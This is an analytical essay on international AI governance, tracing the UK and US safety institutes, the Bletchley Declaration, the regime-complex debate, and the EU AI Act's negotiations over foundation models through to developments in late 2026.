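A British official told Bloomberg that the Americans had informed Britain of their planned institute months earlier and that the two governments had meant the announcement to coincide with the summit. An American official said the administration had worked very closely with the British. Both officials were anonymous and had good reason to deny any quarrel.

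Public documents indicate that the British and American governments had talked before 1 November, but not that they had been talking for months. The Commerce Department's announcement already names the British institute as a partner. Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute* reports that Raimondo committed the American institute to a formal partnership with the British one at the summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, which announced the British institute's launch, lists agreements with the United States and Singapore.

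If the British official's account is right, Sunak knew that an American institute was coming when he promised the world's first one on 26 October. He may just have wanted to announce it before the summit, but the date also guaranteed that Britain would be first. The two governments could easily have cooperated on the institutes while each tried to get the credit.

Sunak denied that the Americans had overshadowed him. "I think actually the opposite," he told Politico, and said he was really pleased about both the speech and the executive order. He told Harris her speech was "incredibly significant". James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, told Perrigo, "This isn't about hoarding, this is about sharing." A host would say these things whether or not he was annoyed, so they are weak evidence of how the British hosts felt.

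Michael Frank of CSIS argues in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* that the American and British institutes would complement each other, with the American one turning policy into technical guidance and the British one working on research and sharing it internationally. He worries that Britain is too close to the United States to act as an independent arbiter, and that the EU and China might challenge its position for that reason.

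Frank also reports the view of an unnamed policymaker familiar with the various international talks, who did not expect binding international rules soon. In this person's view, the G7 code was meant to establish a common language among like-minded allies and then extend it to more countries. The testing plan fits that description, because it covered all of the G7 and a few close partners. But 28 countries had agreed the declaration the day before the smaller group made its plan, so governments were not always starting with allies and then bringing in others.

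Lang (2023), in the Atlantic Council article *AI governance on a global stage*, found the same themes in the US order, the G7 documents and the declaration: rules in proportion to risk, testing of advanced models, and international technical standards. The American and G7 texts are alike partly because of cooperation, since G7 ministers had drawn on the July commitments. The declaration is vaguer, and Lang notes that its signatories refer to "safety testing" without explaining what it would involve. The three texts did not yet create common rules, because they define the most advanced AI differently. Only the American one uses a threshold of computing power, so a company could fall within one definition and outside another.

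China's signature is stronger evidence of cooperation because China had the most reason to stay away. Britain had invited it against the advice of a former prime minister, and the United States had tightened its chip controls two weeks before the summit. Sunak told Politico that it had been a long time since Britain, the United States, the Europeans and China had "all signed the same bit of paper". Two weeks after the summit, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, though Eto does not claim that Bletchley caused this.

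China signed but still had complaints. Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister who led the Chinese delegation, called at the summit for equal rights to advanced AI, which Mok read as an indirect protest against the chip controls. Mok thought China wanted to be "in the room" but was waiting to see how things developed. China was also not part of the testing plan, in which governments proposed to work with others that had "aligned interests". Chinese officials who complained about exclusive groups could have cited Bletchley's second day as an example.

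### A regime complex, and a weak one

Political scientists already called this kind of arrangement a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping international institutions on one subject, with none in charge of the others. The usual example is climate policy, which has UN treaties, a scientific panel, several funds, and coalitions of cities and companies, all with different members.

Klein and Patrick argued in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI would develop in the same way. The technology raises too many kinds of problem for one organization, they thought, and the major powers trust each other too little to create one. They saw real advantages in this:

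- Different bodies can work on different problems at once, such as scientific assessment, technical standards and military use.
- Membership can vary with the subject. Some work needs every country, while a small group of allies can move faster on other things.
- Governments can start with voluntary codes and declarations, without waiting years for a treaty.

Two of the autumn 2023 initiatives, Bengio's report and the UN body, were meant to inform governments. Fewer parties joined the testing plan than the declaration, and none of the international texts needed ratification.

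Klein and Patrick also describe two drawbacks of a regime complex. With nobody coordinating the whole, institutions can duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and it becomes harder to hold any government to account. A regime complex also makes forum shopping easier, where governments choose the venue that best suits their interests or set up a new one if none does. They warn that forum shopping is especially common between rivals such as the United States and China, and cite cyberspace as a field where such rivalry has badly fragmented international cooperation.

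China's preference for the UN is a plausible case of forum shopping. Huang points out that developing countries have far more influence there than in the G7 or the OECD, and Xi's initiative was aimed largely at them. But China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, which is also a straightforward reason to prefer the UN. The idea that China was shopping for a favourable forum is an interpretation of this documented preference. Klein and Patrick recommend including more countries in some of the work to limit rivalry, and for this reason they call Britain's decision to invite China "prudent".

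Klein and Patrick are also sceptical of the similarities between the texts. Bodies as different as the G7, UNESCO (the UN's cultural and scientific agency) and China's foreign ministry had all endorsed AI that is "safe", "fair" and "transparent". Klein and Patrick think this shared wording hides large differences in values and domestic law.

Every G20 member supports fairness in AI, but they apply it differently. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) reports that the EU applies the principle to facial recognition by banning it, whereas China permits systems that recognize people's ethnicity, in the name of social stability. This oversimplifies European law, because the AI Act lets the police use facial recognition in some cases, but the contrast is still large.

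Klein and Patrick wrote mainly about a future regime complex, but Roberts and colleagues believed one already existed. They called it weak because its institutions had some links but mostly worked separately. They accepted some separation, since the people negotiating limits on autonomous weapons had little need to coordinate with those writing risk-management standards for businesses. They saw damage where several bodies did the same job, such as writing general principles for AI, and none became authoritative. Companies could also forum shop, since at least four international bodies were writing technical standards for AI.

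Voluntary agreements also had a poor record. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had since worked with the agency on tools to carry it out. Those that did nothing faced no penalty. This is a discouraging precedent for the Bletchley Declaration, which was also non-binding.

Roberts and colleagues attribute the weakness to two sets of problems. States see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, so they distrust each other's intentions, and American export controls and talk of an "arms race" make this worse. International institutions could reduce the distrust, but many are slow, have overlapping mandates and must satisfy more members than they once did. Creating another institution might therefore add to the fragmentation. Roberts and colleagues would rather see existing bodies share information, agree who does what,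 and settle conflicts between their rules.

Roberts and colleagues doubted that Britain's AI Safety Institute could supply the expert knowledge that such coordination needs, because Britain had set it up unilaterally and other countries had given it a "lukewarm reception". That judgement seems too harsh, since the institute already had agreements with the United States and Singapore in its first days, though two partners fall well short of international recognition. Roberts and colleagues suggested the OECD as a stopgap, preferably with a mandate from the G20, which includes China, but they were not confident that the G20 would grant one, partly because China continued to favour the UN.

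## The AI Act deal and what became of each effort by December 2026

When the Bletchley summit ended, the EU was still negotiating the only comprehensive law among the six efforts. France, Germany and Italy nearly stopped the law in November 2023 by rejecting binding rules for foundation models, but the deal of 8 December kept them. The European Commission now enforces those rules. In the United States, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The G7, UN, Chinese and British efforts have continued in changed forms but have not gained legal force.

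### The dispute over foundation models

At the trilogue on 24 October 2023, negotiators moved towards a tiered approach, with some duties for every foundation model and stricter ones for the most powerful. Parliament had wanted one set of duties for all of them, and gave this up, according to Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*

Spain's draft of 5 November would require every provider to document its model's performance and limits and show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks (roughly, harms that could spread widely because many products rely on the same model) and have auditing duties. The two sides still disagreed on how to define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months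 of the law taking effect, while Parliament wanted them in the law itself.

Then France and Germany, supported by Italy, opposed any such rules at a Council working group on 9 November. The next day, the European Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting because Spain no longer had a clear negotiating mandate. Kohn and van Neerven place the walkout at the working group meeting, but they have probably merged two events, since IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* also dates it to Friday, 10 November. Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser, said that as he left the room he would have given the law at most a 10% chance, but by the following Wednesday he was back to 50-50.

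The three governments argued that danger comes from how people use AI, not from the model itself. They also had companies to protect. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* describes how the French start-up Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha had campaigned against regulating foundation models. Cédric O, President Macron's former digital minister and one of Mistral's owners and advisers, warned in October that the AI Act could "kill" the company. But as Kohn and van Neerven point out, the stricter tier would have applied mostly to non-European developers. Mistral therefore had less to fear from the tiers than from Parliament's original plan, at least until its models became much larger.

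On 18 November Italy, France and Germany circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, a document covering a model's capabilities, intended uses and limits, along with matters such as bias studies and red-teaming. A governance body could check how companies applied the cards, and companies could report each other's breaches to it.

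The three governments wanted no sanctions at first. Under their proposal, the EU could introduce sanctions only after an observation period, if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements without correcting the problem, and after a study of what had gone wrong. *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (Euractiv, 2023) quotes a parliament official as saying, "This is a declaration of war."

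Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it. Bareis also argued that the plan would shift the cost of compliance from a few large developers to the thousands of smaller businesses and public agencies that build on their models. The second point is stronger, because a hospital or small firm adapting a model usually can't examine how someone else trained it. Bareis went too far in writing that there would be no external check, given the proposed governance body. Still, a company could have ignored the code for a long time before paying anything.

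### Did the other efforts influence the EU talks?

The three governments wrote that the codes of conduct "could follow principles defined at the G7 level through the Hiroshima process". France, Germany and Italy are the only EU countries in the G7, whose leaders had issued the Hiroshima code of conduct less than three weeks earlier. The Commission had welcomed that code as a complement to the AI Act, but the three governments were using the same process to argue for a weaker Act.

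But the G7 code probably did not cause their opposition. German Chancellor Olaf Scholz had already said in October that France and Germany did not want to affect the development of models in Europe. In late October, ministers from the three countries met in Rome and promised to reduce "unnecessary administrative burdens" on companies, a phrase that reappears in the November paper.

The paper does not mention the US order or Bletchley. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, did use the summit to argue that "before regulating, we must innovate", though he could have made the same argument elsewhere.

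Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, spoke of an "urge to come to an agreement" a few days after the walkout. IAPP reports that he connected this urge with the US order, the British summit and the G7 code, and quotes him as wanting "to put our chip on the table". His comments are good evidence that the other efforts added to the pressure for a deal, though the EU's own deadlines were already pressing.

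The United States may also have influenced the text. On 19 November, three weeks after Biden's order, the Commission proposed using computing power as the initial measure of systemic risk. It may have borrowed the idea from the order, but neither TIME nor Kohn and van Neerven report that it did, and there is no other documented link between the order and the Act's wording.

### The compromise

The Commission's proposal of 19 November kept two tiers but weakened them. All developers would publish model cards, and those whose models posed a systemic risk would have extra duties, with codes of practice explaining how to meet them. The proposal did not mention sanctions. Parliament's negotiators were willing to accept a code if binding rules on testing and cybersecurity came with it, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.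 On 27 November, Spain replied that it would not go beyond codes of conduct.

Member states then revised Spain's mandate, and the last trilogue began on 6 December. By early the next morning the negotiators had provisional terms on foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models. They spent much of the remaining time on police use of AI, as IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports.

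The table shows the two tiers and is based on the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* and Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The AI Office is a new body within the Commission.

| | All general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which models? | Every model, whatever its size | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and others that the AI Office designates |
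| What must the developer do? | Write technical documentation, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data | All of that, and also test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it from attack and report serious incidents |
| Are open-source models exempt? | Mostly, but not from the copyright policy or the summary | No |

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. A computing cluster performing 10²⁰ operations a second would reach the EU's threshold in about 28 hours and the American one in 11.6 days. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have fallen in the EU's stricter tier but outside the American reporting duty. The EU also requires developers to test models in that tier, which Biden's order did not expressly do.

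France, Germany and Italy got their codes, but with a different purpose. Until the EU has technical standards, developers of models with systemic risk may use a code of practice to show that they comply with their duties. Those duties are binding, and breaking them can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023). Parliament therefore won on the main question, although it had given up strict rules for every model.

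France remained sceptical, and it was unclear until the last moment whether member states would approve the final text, but they did on 2 February 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *EU countries approve technical details of AI Act*). The EU published the law that July.

### The AI Act in force

The Act's first bans, on practices such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. In mid-2026 the Council and the European Parliament added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. This ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

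The same amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Rules for uses such as screening job applicants will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. One reason is that the official technical standards, which companies can follow to be presumed compliant, are late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", since they mainly give the EU more time. The delay does at least spare companies from having to guess how to comply without the standards.

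The rules on general-purpose models, which had nearly caused the Act to fail, have moved faster. They began to apply in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). None of the measures announced in October 2023 had given an authority all three powers. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

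### What became of the other five efforts

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, so the reporting duty lasted less than a year. Three days later he signed an order that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. His administration has since moved back towards oversight. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that calls for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July.

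The G7 code has gained a reporting system and more supporters. In May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group of 49 countries and regions, mostly OECD members, according to CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*. This roughly matches the plan an unnamed policymaker had described after Bletchley, which was to start with allies. The OECD developed the reporting framework at the G7's request and launched it in February 2025. Organizations voluntarily report how they apply the code, and their answers are public. CAIDP lists reports from organizations including the model developer AI21, the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and Fayston Preparatory School. Because the code is meant for developers of the most advanced AI, the school's participation suggests that the number of reports is a poor measure of the code's influence on those developers.

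The UN's advisory body published its final report in September 2024. It recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments but not, for the time being, an agency with inspection powers. UN members endorsed both ideas that month in the Global Digital Compact. In August 2025 the General Assembly decided that a panel of 40 experts would summarize the evidence every year and that the dialogue would meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The result is much closer to the climate panel than to the nuclear agency, the two models Guterres had mentioned in 2023.

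China followed its initiative with a Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, the same day Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. The action plan still gives the UN the main role in AI governance, but a separate organization based in China would presumably give Beijing more say over the agenda. Trump had published his own AI action plan three days earlier. As in 2023, the close dates are weak evidence that one government was responding to another, because Li was speaking at a conference that Shanghai holds every year.

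The Bletchley summit led to a series of summits, though later hosts gave less attention to catastrophic risks. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, all three countries endorsed a broad, non-binding declaration. Yoshua Bengio's team has continued the scientific review that Britain commissioned, publishing its first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026.

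Both safety institutes still test advanced models, but under new names that drop the word "safety". Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June and remains part of NIST.

### Autumn 2026

Governments and the UN again launched several efforts within weeks of each other in autumn 2026. On 29 September, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI (Arnold & Porter, November 2026, *What's In A Name?*). Six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external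 auditor*). The accord resembles the American commitments of July 2023, which four of the six companies also made, more than it resembles Biden's order. The order was binding but did not require outside auditors.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Unlike the G7 code, the Paris Call began with named companies, but far fewer governments joined it than the 28 that agreed the Bletchley Declaration. Its promises on testing and incidents overlap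 with duties that developers of the most powerful models sold in Europe already have under the AI Act.

On 23 November, Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). This went further than his October 2023 request to experts for recommendations, because it asked governments for an agreement. He still cannot make them reach one, and the American vote against the scientific panel suggests that including the United States would be hard.

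A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact, which would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain plans to pursue it through its G20 presidency in 2027 (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, which stayed out of the Paris Call, so the compact could in principle bring them together. In early December it was still a proposal, with no signatories.

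None of the four efforts had the support from both the American and Chinese governments that the Bletchley Declaration had in 2023, and none was legally binding. The companies involved faced more legal pressure than in 2023, but it came from the EU's AI Act and American export controls.
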